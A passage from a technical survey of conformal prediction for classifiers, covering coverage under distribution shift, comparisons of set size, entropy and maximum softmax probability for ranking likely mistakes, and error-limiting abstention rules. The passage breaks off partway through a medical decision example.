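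Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the correction on wines in three quality classes, whose frequencies changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage closely matched the target with the true ratios and was slightly lower with estimated ratios, though still better than without a correction. They prove only that coverage with estimated ratios reaches the target in the limit as the samples used for the estimate grow, under some further conditions.

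Class-wise thresholds do not require estimating class frequencies. If coverage is at least 90% within every class, it is at least 90% for any mix of the classes. Similarly, separate thresholds for day and night photographs protect against a change in the proportion of each. However, each class or group needs enough calibration examples. All these methods fail if the inputs within a class change, for example because a new strain of flu causes different symptoms.

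### Fixed weights for gradual drift

When data drift over time, recent examples usually resemble the next one more closely than old ones do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proposes weights that the analyst chooses in advance, without estimating any ratio. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets out, each example gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new input a weight of 1. The normalised weights are

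w̃_i = w_i / (1 + w₁ + … + w_n)

The threshold is the smallest score at which the combined normalised weight reaches 1 − α. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i · TV(Z, Zⁱ)

Here Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the weighting does not reduce coverage. Otherwise, giving low weights to the examples least similar to the new one keeps the sum small. For independent examples, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

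Suppose the distribution of independent examples changes by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance from each example to the next. An example from k steps ago then contributes a distance of at most 0.0002k. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration examples, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. Making each weight 0.99 times that of the next more recent example lowers this bound to 2 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 200.

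The rate of drift is usually unknown, so the formula shows how weighting helps but doesn't give users a reliable number. Fixed weights also react slowly to a sudden change. With the factor of 0.99, the first 50 examples after the change have only 39% of the total weight. The method needs a steady supply of new labels, although it can use them as they arrive.

### Adjusting the error level online

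If the true label becomes known soon after each prediction, the procedure can correct itself without a model of the shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Gibbs and Candès, starts from the idea that even when an error level of 10% no longer produces 10% misses, some other level may. The method searches for it with the update

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error level, α_t is the level used for prediction t, and err_t is 1 if that prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The user chooses a positive step size γ. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and each hit raises it by 0.005. The changes balance when there is one miss for every nine hits.

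Adding up the updates from 1 to T gives

share of misses = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. At or below zero, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level rises, and at or above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. If the level starts at 0.10 in the example above, between 8.1% and 10.3% of the first 1,000 predictions must be misses. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

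The result concerns only an average over time, so the sets can meet it without being useful. In the example, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to −0.035, and at least the next eight inputs then get every label, however easy they are to classify. A smaller γ prevents such swings but makes the method slower to react and loosens the bound on the share of misses.

Later versions choose the step size automatically. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one of them, DtACI. DtACI runs several copies of the update with different step sizes and uses a weighted average of their levels. After each true label arrives, it reduces the weight of copies whose levels fitted badly. It also spreads a small part of the total weight evenly over all copies, so a copy that did badly before a change can recover quickly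 afterwards.

Claims about how well the method tracks the right level at a particular time need more assumptions than claims about its long-run average coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that much of the original theory assumes a fixed reference distribution for the scores. This is unrealistic under distribution shift, because an analyst would want to update both the model and the scores with recent data. The update is also of little use when labels arrive late, as with a diagnosis that takes months to confirm.

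### Shifts of unknown form

Pseudo-calibration addresses the case in which an analyst has inputs from the new distribution but no labels, and can't assume that the relation between input and label is unchanged. The simplest version treats the classifier's own predictions on the new inputs as their true labels and computes the threshold from them. Siahkali and colleagues analyse this version with a score based on logits:

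s(x, y) = (largest logit of any other class) − z_y

Apart from ties, the predicted class has a negative score and every other class has a positive one. All the scores used to set the threshold belong to predicted classes, so any finite threshold is also negative. Only the predicted class can then enter the set, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. The paper proves that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a loss, which is at least the error rate on the new data. It also proves that, if class frequencies stay the same, this loss is at most the loss on the old data plus a term that grows with the size of the shift.

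Their improved version uses softmax entropy. It keeps the predicted label where entropy is low and substitutes a random label where entropy is high. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The entropy cutoff comes from labelled old data: it is the highest value at which the procedure still reaches the target there. The table gives coverage and average set size at a target of 80%:

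| Data and noise level | Old threshold | Predicted labels | Predicted and random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 75.9%, 0.91 | 70.0%, 0.79 | 90.1%, 1.46 | 80.2%, 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0%, 0.83 | 29.1%, 0.79 | 78.4%, 4.84 | 80.0%, 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0%, 5.01 | 26.4%, 0.81 | 86.1%, 24.56 | 79.7%, 17.05 |
| Handwritten digits, 2.0 | 23.9%, 0.41 | 33.4%, 0.80 | 52.5%, 2.27 | 80.3%, 5.52 |

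Using only predicted labels was often worse than keeping the old threshold. Adding random labels helped greatly, but coverage exceeded the target in some cases and fell 27 percentage points short for the noisiest digits. Without true labels, an analyst can't tell whether coverage is too high or too low, so the method is better as a stopgap while someone collects labels than as a substitute for them.

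Even a small labelled sample from the new population can restore marginal coverage when used as a calibration set. To make coverage more even as well, Zhou and colleagues split such a sample in two. They use one part to train what they call an audit model, the model mentioned earlier that predicts when the classifier will be right, and the other part to set the threshold. The audit model can use the input itself and signals such as the maximum softmax probability and the entropy.

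With two classes, the audit model's output can replace the old probabilities. If the old classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.97 but the audit model estimates a 0.60 chance that this label is correct, the new probabilities are 0.60 for "tumour" and 0.40 for "no tumour". The conformal step then proceeds as usual, and its marginal guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images with a classifier trained at one hospital. In the new population, 10% of the images came from another hospital. The labelled sample had between 200 and 2,000 images. Ordinary conformal prediction with new labels reached 90% coverage overall, but coverage was well below 90% on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions had higher coverage on those images, and their sets were similar in average size. Retraining the classifier on the same labels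 led to larger sets that did not distinguish reliable from unreliable cases.

For the version that uses the audit model to separate reliable from unreliable inputs, Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much misplaced inputs weaken the guarantee. In the group G that a perfect audit model would define, coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · P(wrong group) / P(G)

Suppose the target is 90%, the unreliable group makes up 20% of inputs, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs. The guaranteed coverage in that group is 79%. If the model misplaces 10%, the guarantee drops to 35%. An audit model trained on only a hundred or so examples may well make that many errors, and giving it more of the labelled sample leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold.

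## Set size, entropy and maximum probability as rankings of difficulty

A user who can check only 100 of 1,000 predictions by hand needs a ranking that puts the likely mistakes first. The sizes of the prediction sets might provide one, and analysts often read a larger set as a sign of a harder input. The coverage guarantee does not rank inputs, because it concerns an average over all of them. Maximum softmax probability and softmax entropy can also rank inputs, and neither needs a calibration set.

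| | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax entropy | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to compute it | One softmax output | One softmax output | One softmax output and the conformal threshold |
| Labelled data after training | None | None | A calibration set |
| Choices by the user | None | None | Score and error level |
| Range with K classes | 1/K to 1 | 0 to ln K | Whole numbers from 0 to K |
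| Meaning | Estimated chance that the top class is right | How evenly the probability is spread | Number of labels that score at or below the threshold |

The maximum probability is a reliable estimate of the chance that the predicted class is correct only if the classifier is well calibrated, and checking calibration requires labelled data. Set size has few possible values, so many inputs tie in the ranking.

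### With two classes, set size adds no ranking information

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its maximum softmax probability is m, so the other class has probability 1 − m. With the probability score, a label enters the set if its probability is at least 1 − q, where q is the conformal threshold. There are two cases:

- If 1 − q is at most 0.5, the more probable label always enters. The other label enters only if 1 − m ≥ 1 − q, which means m ≤ q. The set therefore has two labels when m ≤ q and one label when m > q.
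- If 1 − q is above 0.5, the less probable label never enters. The more probable one enters only if m ≥ 1 − q. The set therefore has one label when m ≥ 1 − q and is empty otherwise.

In both cases, set size depends only on which side of a single threshold the maximum probability falls. With a threshold of 0.72, inputs with maximum probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99 both get one label, and inputs with 0.51 and 0.72 both get two. The conformal step adds a coverage guarantee but discards the order of inputs with the same set size. With two classes, softmax entropy also depends only on the maximum probability, so set size adds nothing to that ranking either.

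If accuracy rises with confidence, the cut can only lower the expected AUROC. Otherwise it can raise AUROC by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count one half. Pavlovic's nine predictions had an AUROC of 61% when ranked by maximum probability. If they came from a two-class classifier, set size would give 67% with a threshold of 0.65 and 58% with a threshold of 0.75.

With more classes, set size can also depend on the smaller probabilities. For example, the output (0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05) has a higher maximum than (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) and lower entropy (0.97 nats against 1.24), so both softmax signals rank it as less uncertain. But at the threshold of 0.72, which admits labels with a probability of at least 0.28, the first output's set has two labels, because its second-highest probability is 0.30, and the other output's set has only one.

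### When the signals disagree

Output C has almost the highest possible entropy and almost the lowest possible maximum probability. In the worked example with a 90% target, the set for A had one label, the set for B had two and the set for C was empty, so ranking by size alone would make C the least uncertain of the three. With a 95% target, the sets had one, three and four labels, which gives the same ranking as entropy and maximum probability.

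*Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Karimi and Samavi, 2023) avoids this reversal by giving an empty set the maximum uncertainty of 1. For other sets, it divides the set size by the number of classes and derives a lower and an upper bound from this ratio. With 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, the bounds are 0.07 and 0.12 for output A, and 0.30 and 0.36 for output B. Karimi and Samavi describe the ratio as a replaceable heuristic, so these are not bounds on the chance of a mistake.

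Their treatment of empty sets is sensible for the probability score. A set is empty exactly when the maximum probability is below the cutoff, so ranking empty sets as the most uncertain never contradicts the ranking by maximum probability. The usual fix, adding the most probable label to an empty set, instead makes C tie with A.

In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between set size and the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. Conformal confidence (one minus the second-largest p-value) also correlated only weakly with entropy. Astronomers often disagree about the class of a radio galaxy, so the researchers collected several opinions on each of 1,256 images and sampled the calibration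 labels from those opinions.

Walls and colleagues suggest that the measures capture different aspects of uncertainty. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the conformal signals and the entropy came from different networks. They also note that the conformal signals are limited, because with three classes set size has very few levels, and conformal confidence depends only on the second label, not on how well the first one fits.

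### How set size is related to entropy

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy of the true class probabilities given the input, averaged over inputs. It measures how unpredictable the labels are even when those probabilities are known, whereas softmax entropy uses a network's estimates of them.

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, bound this quantity using only set size and coverage. They treat a prediction set as a list of candidates from a decoder, a device that tries to recover a message from a noisy signal. With K classes, an error level α below 0.5 and a large calibration set, their simplest bound is approximately

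H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[ln(K − |S|) | miss] + (1 − α) · E[ln |S| | hit]

where |S| is the set size and h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). The bound follows from identifying the label in two steps. Learning whether the set contains the true label resolves at most h(α) nats. After a hit, |S| candidates remain, and after a miss, K − |S| remain.

Suppose a classifier with 100 classes has 90% coverage and always returns two labels. The bound is then 0.33 + 0.46 + 0.62 = 1.41 nats, compared with a maximum entropy of 4.61 nats. If it always returns five labels, the bound rises to 2.23 nats. Small sets with high coverage therefore show that the labels are fairly predictable.

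Large sets do not show the opposite, because a poor model or an uninformative score may produce them. The bound also applies only to averages over all inputs, so it does not justify ranking individual inputs by set size.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, derive an exact relation. They assign each set a cost, which is its size plus a penalty of 1/λ if it misses the true label, with λ between 0 and 1. Adding a label of probability p costs 1 and reduces the expected penalty by p/λ, so the best set contains every label with p ≥ λ. This is the form of set that the probability score produces, with λ as the cutoff. Its expected cost is

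H_λ = Σ_k min(1, p_k / λ)

The average of min(1, p/λ) over all λ from 0 to 1 is p − p ln p. Summed over the classes, this gives 1 plus the Shannon entropy. If the running examples' probabilities are right, the costs are:

| Output | λ = 0.12 | λ = 0.28 | λ = 0.50 | Average over all λ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.83 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
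| C | 4.00 | 3.57 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 1.38 |

At λ = 0.28, output C has the highest loss because its set is empty and therefore certain to miss the true label. C ranked as the least uncertain by set size alone because set size doesn't include the penalty for a miss.

The same averaging applies to information gain, the drop in uncertainty from observing a new feature of the input. Shannon information is the average gain over all cutoffs λ. Zhang and Bates prove that the reduction in average set size lies between the gains at two cutoffs, the ones calibrated with and without the new feature, up to errors from a finite calibration set and imperfect probabilities. They also prove that, up to similar errors, adding noise to a feature can't make it reduce average set size more. In experiments with small calibration sets, degraded features sometimes appeared more useful than the originals.

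Because set size reflects only part of the range of cutoffs, it can favour different features from Shannon information. In one simulation, two features carried almost the same Shannon information, but one reduced set size more at targets above 60% and the other at lower targets. Zhang and Bates then selected features of CIFAR-100 images one at a time. At a 90% target, choosing features by set-size reduction gave sets with an average of 12.7 labels, compared with 13.8 for Shannon information and 14.2 for random choice. This advantage is partly built in, because the set-size criterion directly selects for smaller sets. But for someone who will use 90% prediction sets, set size is the more relevant measure of a feature's value.

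### The gap between full and split sets

Neither softmax entropy nor split set size distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, compared full and split conformal sets to look for this distinction. Full conformal prediction refits the model with the new input and each candidate label in turn. The refit also includes the calibration examples, which tends to make the model more accurate and the sets smaller. But training on a candidate label raises that label's probability, which can bring wrong labels into the set.

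Zargarbashi and colleagues call the rise in a label's probability "formability", and connect it to epistemic uncertainty through Bayesian learning. A Bayesian model gives each plausible network a weight and averages their outputs. Adding the input with label c multiplies each network's weight by the probability it gave to c. If w is the average probability of c before this update, then

formability of c = (variance of c's probability across networks) / w

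Suppose two networks have equal weight, and one gives class c a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5. After the update, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The formability is the increase of 0.32, which equals the variance of 0.16 divided by the original average of 0.5. If both networks give c a probability of 0.5, the update changes nothing and the formability is zero. The average output and its entropy are the same in both cases before the update, but only the first case involves disagreement about what the data imply.

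The same effect appeared in a simulation with clusters of points from different classes. As the clusters moved closer together, a point at the centre became more ambiguous but had more data near it. Softmax entropy stayed at its maximum throughout, while the variance estimated from formability fell.

On CIFAR-10 and a graph dataset, the gap in size between full and split conformal prediction sets shrank as the calibration set grew or the number of features fell, and full sets eventually became smaller than split ones. This fits the theory, because one candidate label changes the model less when there is more data.

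However, the gap is a poor signal for individual inputs. It reflects only whether each label entered or left the set, and additions can cancel removals, so a gap of zero does not mean that epistemic uncertainty is low. Formability itself is continuous, and in many of the image and graph tests it detected errors about as well as the best existing methods. Its main drawback, shared with full conformal prediction, is the computation needed for refitting.

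### Detecting mistakes

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, provide the most detailed direct comparison of set size, entropy and maximum probability. They tested seven combinations of an image dataset and a trained network, with accuracies from 57% to 94%. They randomly split the images for each combination ten times, usually into 5,000 for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation. They computed every signal from the same softmax outputs, so only the ranking differed.

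Besides set size at targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, they tested five summaries of all the conformal p-values for an input, which together determine its set at every error level. One summary is the average logarithm of set size over all error levels from 0 to 1, called the average log size below. To calculate it, the researchers first raise the largest p-value to 1, which is equivalent to repairing empty sets, and sort the p-values from largest to smallest:

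average log size = Σ_j (p-value₍ⱼ₎ − p-value₍ⱼ₊₁₎) · log₂ j

The p-value after the last one counts as zero. The averages for outputs A, B and C are 0.10, 0.23 and 0.20. C's average is slightly below B's because the repair discards the fact that none of C's labels fits well. Chau and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest reporting the original largest p-value separately.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting mistakes, with the probability score and repaired empty sets. ImageNetV2 appears twice because the researchers tested two networks on it.

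| Dataset | Accuracy | Maximum probability | Entropy | Set size, 90% target | Set size, 99% target | Average log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.4% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 64.1% | 78.1% | 89.5% |
| ImageNetV2, ResNetv2-50 | 68.9% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 84.8% |
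| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.2% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-18 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 77.5% | 83.3% |

Set size never beat the maximum probability here, and it failed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at a 90% coverage target. Both classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, so their least confident inputs had empty sets. After the repair, every set had one label, so set size ranked inputs no better than chance. Without the repair, it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 23.6% on CIFAR-10, because the inputs most likely to be misclassified had the smallest sets.

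A coverage target well above the classifier's accuracy avoids this problem. For the less accurate classifiers, 90% was already high enough, and 99% made the ranking worse. A user who wants to rank inputs by set size therefore has to choose the target for that purpose, and the best target for ranking may not be the coverage the user needs.

The average log size does not depend on a single error level, and it ranked mistakes better than all three set sizes on every dataset. Its results against the softmax signals were mixed. Its largest advantage was on Caltech-101, where it reached 89.5% and maximum probability reached 82.4%. But the second-largest softmax probability, which requires no calibration set, reached 88.8% there, so most of the gain came from using a different part of the softmax output rather than from the conformal step.

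A signal that detects mistakes well may still measure poorly how wrong the model is. On Caltech-101, the average log size was far better than entropy at detecting mistakes, but its correlation with the loss (−ln p, where p is the probability given to the true class) was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for entropy.

### Keeping the most reliable predictions

Chau and colleagues also tested how accurate a classifier becomes when it answers only the inputs that a signal ranks as least uncertain. They averaged the accuracy of the retained predictions as the acceptance rate fell from 100% to 10%. With the probability score, average log size gave an average accuracy 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the best of the three set sizes on the four main datasets. On ImageNetV2 with the ResNetv2-50, the averages were 88.1% for average log size, 87.1% for the best set size, 86.9% for maximum probability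 and 85.1% for entropy. On CIFAR-100, they were 87.3% for average log size, maximum probability and entropy, and 86.1% for the best set size.

With each of the adaptive, regularised and sorted scores, however, maximum probability beat all five p-value summaries on all seven combinations, both in detecting mistakes and in selecting predictions to keep. On Caltech-101, changing from the probability score to the adaptive score reduced the result for average log size from 97.8% to 94.4%, while maximum probability gave 96.7%.

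For the sorted score, this follows from the formula, in which the score of every label except the top one depends only on the maximum probability, the label's rank and a random number. After the researchers raise the top label's p-value to 1, their summaries contain no information from the softmax output beyond the maximum probability, and the random numbers can only disturb the ranking it gives.

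These experiments used one trained network per combination, fixed settings for the regularised and sorted scores, and softmax outputs without temperature scaling. The reported errors reflect variation across splits of the images, not across retrained networks. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore a weak basis for choosing a signal for another model.

The p-value summaries are hard to extend to regression. If the score is the absolute residual, every input has the same range of p-values, from 1 at the predicted value down to 1/(n + 1) far away. Chau and colleagues prove that no summary of these p-values alone can distinguish between inputs. The result also covers residuals divided by an estimate of the likely error, although the resulting prediction intervals vary in width, and their widths can still rank inputs.

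### Detecting shifted and unfamiliar inputs

To test the signals under distribution shift, Chau and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 network on 5,000 ordinary images. They then mixed equal numbers of ordinary and shifted images and measured how well each signal separated the two. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C contains distorted versions of the original test images. The AUROCs with the probability score were:

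| Shifted images | Maximum probability | Entropy | Set size, 90% target | Set size, 99% target | Average log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.5% | 85.7% | 50.0% | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.1% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.6% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 68.9% |

The average log set size was consistently a little better than both softmax signals, but the type of shift mattered much more than the choice of signal. None of the three separated CIFAR-10.1 from the original images much better than guessing.

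*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) compares maximum softmax probability with 17 other detectors of unfamiliar images. Many of these detectors use the network's internal features or logits. The "near" unfamiliar images resemble the training data more closely than the "far" ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Maximum probability | Best other detector | Detectors that beat maximum probability |
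|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.7% | 90.7% | 2 of 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.4% | 81.0% | 4 of 17 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 1 of 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.0% | 93.1% | 6 of 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.6% | 82.3% | 10 of 17 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.2% | 94.2% | 11 of 17 |

Maximum probability was competitive on near images but clearly weaker on far ones. No detector was best throughout. Distance to the nearest training examples in the network's feature space worked well on far images and ranked first in two of the six rows, but it did slightly worse than maximum probability on near images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. These results come from small ResNet-18 networks, so they may not hold for larger recent models.

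A conformal p-value can turn any of these detectors into an alarm with a limited rate of false alarms. The analyst runs the detector on a calibration set of familiar inputs, which need no class labels, using a score that is higher for less familiar inputs. Each new input then gets a p-value by the usual formula. If the alarm flags inputs with p-values of at most 0.05, it flags at most 5% of new familiar inputs on average over calibration sets. The method does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar inputs the alarm catches. Apart from ties, the p-values rank inputs as the original scores do, so the conformal step cannot improve a weak detector.

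The false-alarm rate varies with the calibration set in the same way as coverage. Novello and colleagues confirmed this by dividing more than 500,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. They also proposed a corrected AUROC that uses cautious estimates of the false-alarm rate. With 99% confidence that these estimates are not too low, the correction usually reduced the detectors' reported AUROC by 1 to 2 points. This reduction measures how much a finite test can overstate their performance.

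Detectors can in turn supply better conformal scores. For a CIFAR-10 network with a 99.5% coverage target, the average set contained 2.44 labels with softmax probabilities and 1.85 with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those typical of each class. At 95% there was no gain (1.03 labels against 1.04). The Mahalanobis score, like the energy-based scores described earlier, uses information that the softmax output does not contain.

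### Choosing a signal

For finding mistakes on familiar data, maximum softmax probability is the best default. It can be computed without labels, and it was close to the best signal on most of the datasets in Chau and colleagues' comparison. With many classes, the second-largest probability and the average log set size computed with the probability score are also worth testing, because both were much better on Caltech-101. Entropy is a less safe choice with many classes, since a long tail of small probabilities can affect it strongly. Set size at one fixed level is mainly useful when a system reports prediction sets without the probabilities.

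For inputs that look very different from the training data, a detector based on the network's features is often better than any signal computed from softmax probabilities. An analyst who has labelled examples of the expected shift can compare the detector and the softmax signals on them before choosing.

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its sets contain the true label, but it does not guarantee that harder inputs get larger sets. Softmax entropy and maximum softmax probability have neither guarantee. A system can therefore rank cases for review by maximum probability and still show the reviewer a conformal prediction set for each one. The coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but not necessarily among the cases at the top of the list, because the ranking selects for difficulty.

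## Abstaining and deciding with sets or confidence scores

A system that works alongside people needs a rule for which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. One common rule is to answer only when the prediction set has exactly one label. Another is to pass the case on when the maximum softmax probability is below a cutoff.

With two classes and a conformal threshold of at least 0.5, the set rule is a cutoff on the maximum probability, as the previous section showed. The two rules then differ only in how the user sets the cutoff. The set rule's cutoff comes from a target for coverage over all inputs, but someone who lets a system abstain usually wants to limit errors among the cases it accepts.

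### The objection to accepting one-label sets

Mehrtens and colleagues criticise medical studies that try to raise accuracy by accepting only one-label sets. The coverage guarantee does not control how accurate these sets are or how many there are. A user who wants the network's most confident predictions could select them directly by confidence.

Their experiments used the skin photographs described earlier and CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images with and without tumours. They trained five networks on each dataset and drew ten calibration sets per network. On the skin photographs, the share of prediction sets with one label fell as the target coverage rose. When they grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most predictions became uninformative. A clinician who only needs to know whether a spot is malignant learns little from a set that contains both labels.

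The objection is right about the guarantee, but the set rule may still pick the right cases. The rule lacks a check on how often the accepted predictions are wrong.

### Choosing a cutoff that limits errors

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a method from Angelopoulos and Bates that provides this check. The user sets a limit r on the error rate among accepted cases and a small probability δ that the method may fail. With probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the held-out examples, the chosen cutoff c then satisfies

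P(Ŷ ≠ Y | P̂ ≥ c) ≤ r

where Ŷ is the predicted class and P̂ the maximum probability. The method works as follows:

1. List candidate cutoffs in advance, from highest to lowest.
2. For each cutoff, count the accepted held-out examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
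4. Go down the list until a bound exceeds r, and use the last cutoff before that.

Suppose a two-class classifier has 1,000 held-out examples, the limit is 5% and δ is 0.05:

| Cutoff | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 16 | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.85 | 620 | 23 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 33 | 4.7% | 6.3% |
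| 0.60 | 940 | 99 | 10.5% | 12.3% |

The method picks a cutoff of 0.90, which accepts 55% of cases. A cutoff of 0.80 would accept 70%, and its observed error rate is also below 5%. But if its true error rate were exactly 5%, 33 or fewer errors would still occur about 40% of the time, so the observed rate is weak evidence that the true rate is within the 5% limit.

Because testing stops at the first failure, the analyst can try many cutoffs without raising the risk of accepting a bad one. The method can accept a cutoff whose true error rate is above the limit only if it passes the first such cutoff on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

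The last row shows the result of the set rule. At a target coverage of 90%, the conformal threshold is the 901st smallest score, so 99 examples score above it. With two classes, these are the wrong predictions that get a one-label set. If the threshold is 0.60, the rule accepts 94% of cases and is wrong on 10.5% of them. A target of 97% would leave 29 errors among roughly 660 accepted cases, or about 4.4%. A user can therefore reach a desired error rate by trying different coverage targets, but this is an indirect way to choose a cutoff and requires the same bound.

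Even with no errors, the bound requires 59 accepted examples to show an error rate below 5% at δ = 0.05, and 299 to show one below 1%. This is why the accuracy Mehrtens and colleagues could guarantee dropped once they rejected so many cases that too few remained to estimate it. On the tissue images, where the networks were already 97.6% accurate, rejecting more than 40% of cases helped only with far more than 1,000 calibration examples.

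Like marginal coverage, this guarantee is an average, and it can fail under distribution shift.

### Prediction sets for the accepted cases

A system can also abstain on some inputs and return prediction sets for the others. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) use one cutoff to accept inputs and another to build the sets. Among accepted inputs, the method can limit how often the sets miss the true label, or the average of another loss that never rises as the sets grow.

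Using the calibration data to select inputs can break exchangeability, just as using them to choose a model can. The exact version of the method therefore includes the new input when it computes the acceptance cutoff, then applies the conformal step to the accepted calibration examples. This requires a new calculation for every input. A second version computes both cutoffs once and guarantees the limit with probability 1 − δ.

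Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. Both kept the average loss within the limit, and accepted images had much smaller sets than rejected ones. Softmax entropy and energy gave smaller sets than the margin between the two largest probabilities. But the sets were still large, averaging about 2.6 of the five possible grades for accepted retinal photographs, which may be too many to decide on treatment.

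The second version may also need larger prediction sets than these results suggest. With 10,000 calibration examples, an acceptance rate of 70%, a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, the published formula allows misses on at most 7.7% of accepted calibration examples. Xu and colleagues report 9.6% on CIFAR-10 with these settings, so their experiments seem to have used a weaker correction. Neither version gives a guarantee for rejected inputs, and the main theorem does not cover an optional search for cutoffs that produce smaller sets.

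### Combining a probability with costs

Hullman and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities have a clear use when a person makes the final decision. For each action, the person can multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the lowest total. A prediction set does not show which of its labels are more likely, so someone who wants the lowest average loss has no single best way to use it.

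People might use a prediction set in several ways. Suppose a doctor gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a 95% prediction set that contains B and C. One doctor might give the set a total probability of 0.95 and keep B twice as likely as C, which gives 0.63 for B and 0.32 for C. Another might treat the two as equally likely, at 0.50 each. If C is worth treating when its probability is above 0.40, only the second doctor would treat it.

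The argument for probabilities assumes that they are calibrated and that the person deciding has no relevant information that the model lacks. Calibrating the full list of class probabilities can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes. A doctor who has examined the patient may also know something that makes the model's 10% too low, even if 10% is right on average for patients with the same image. Prediction sets have this second problem too, since their coverage doesn't account for what only the doctor knows.

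### Guarding against the worst case

Prediction sets are useful to someone who wants protection against bad outcomes. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a person who wants a guaranteed minimum benefit from each decision. The guarantee must hold in at least a share 1 − α of cases, and the minimum should be as high as possible on average.

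If such a person knows only that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome among the labels in the set is least bad. "Best" here means that no other rule does better under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that sets designed for the decision at hand serve this purpose as well as full knowledge of the probabilities. Ordinary conformal sets ignore the costs, so they may not be the right ones.

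The displays can lead to different decisions, for example when a doctor must either send a patient with a suspicious mole home or order a biopsy. A biopsy has a loss of 1 whatever the result, and sending home a patient without melanoma has a loss of 0. The prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.04.

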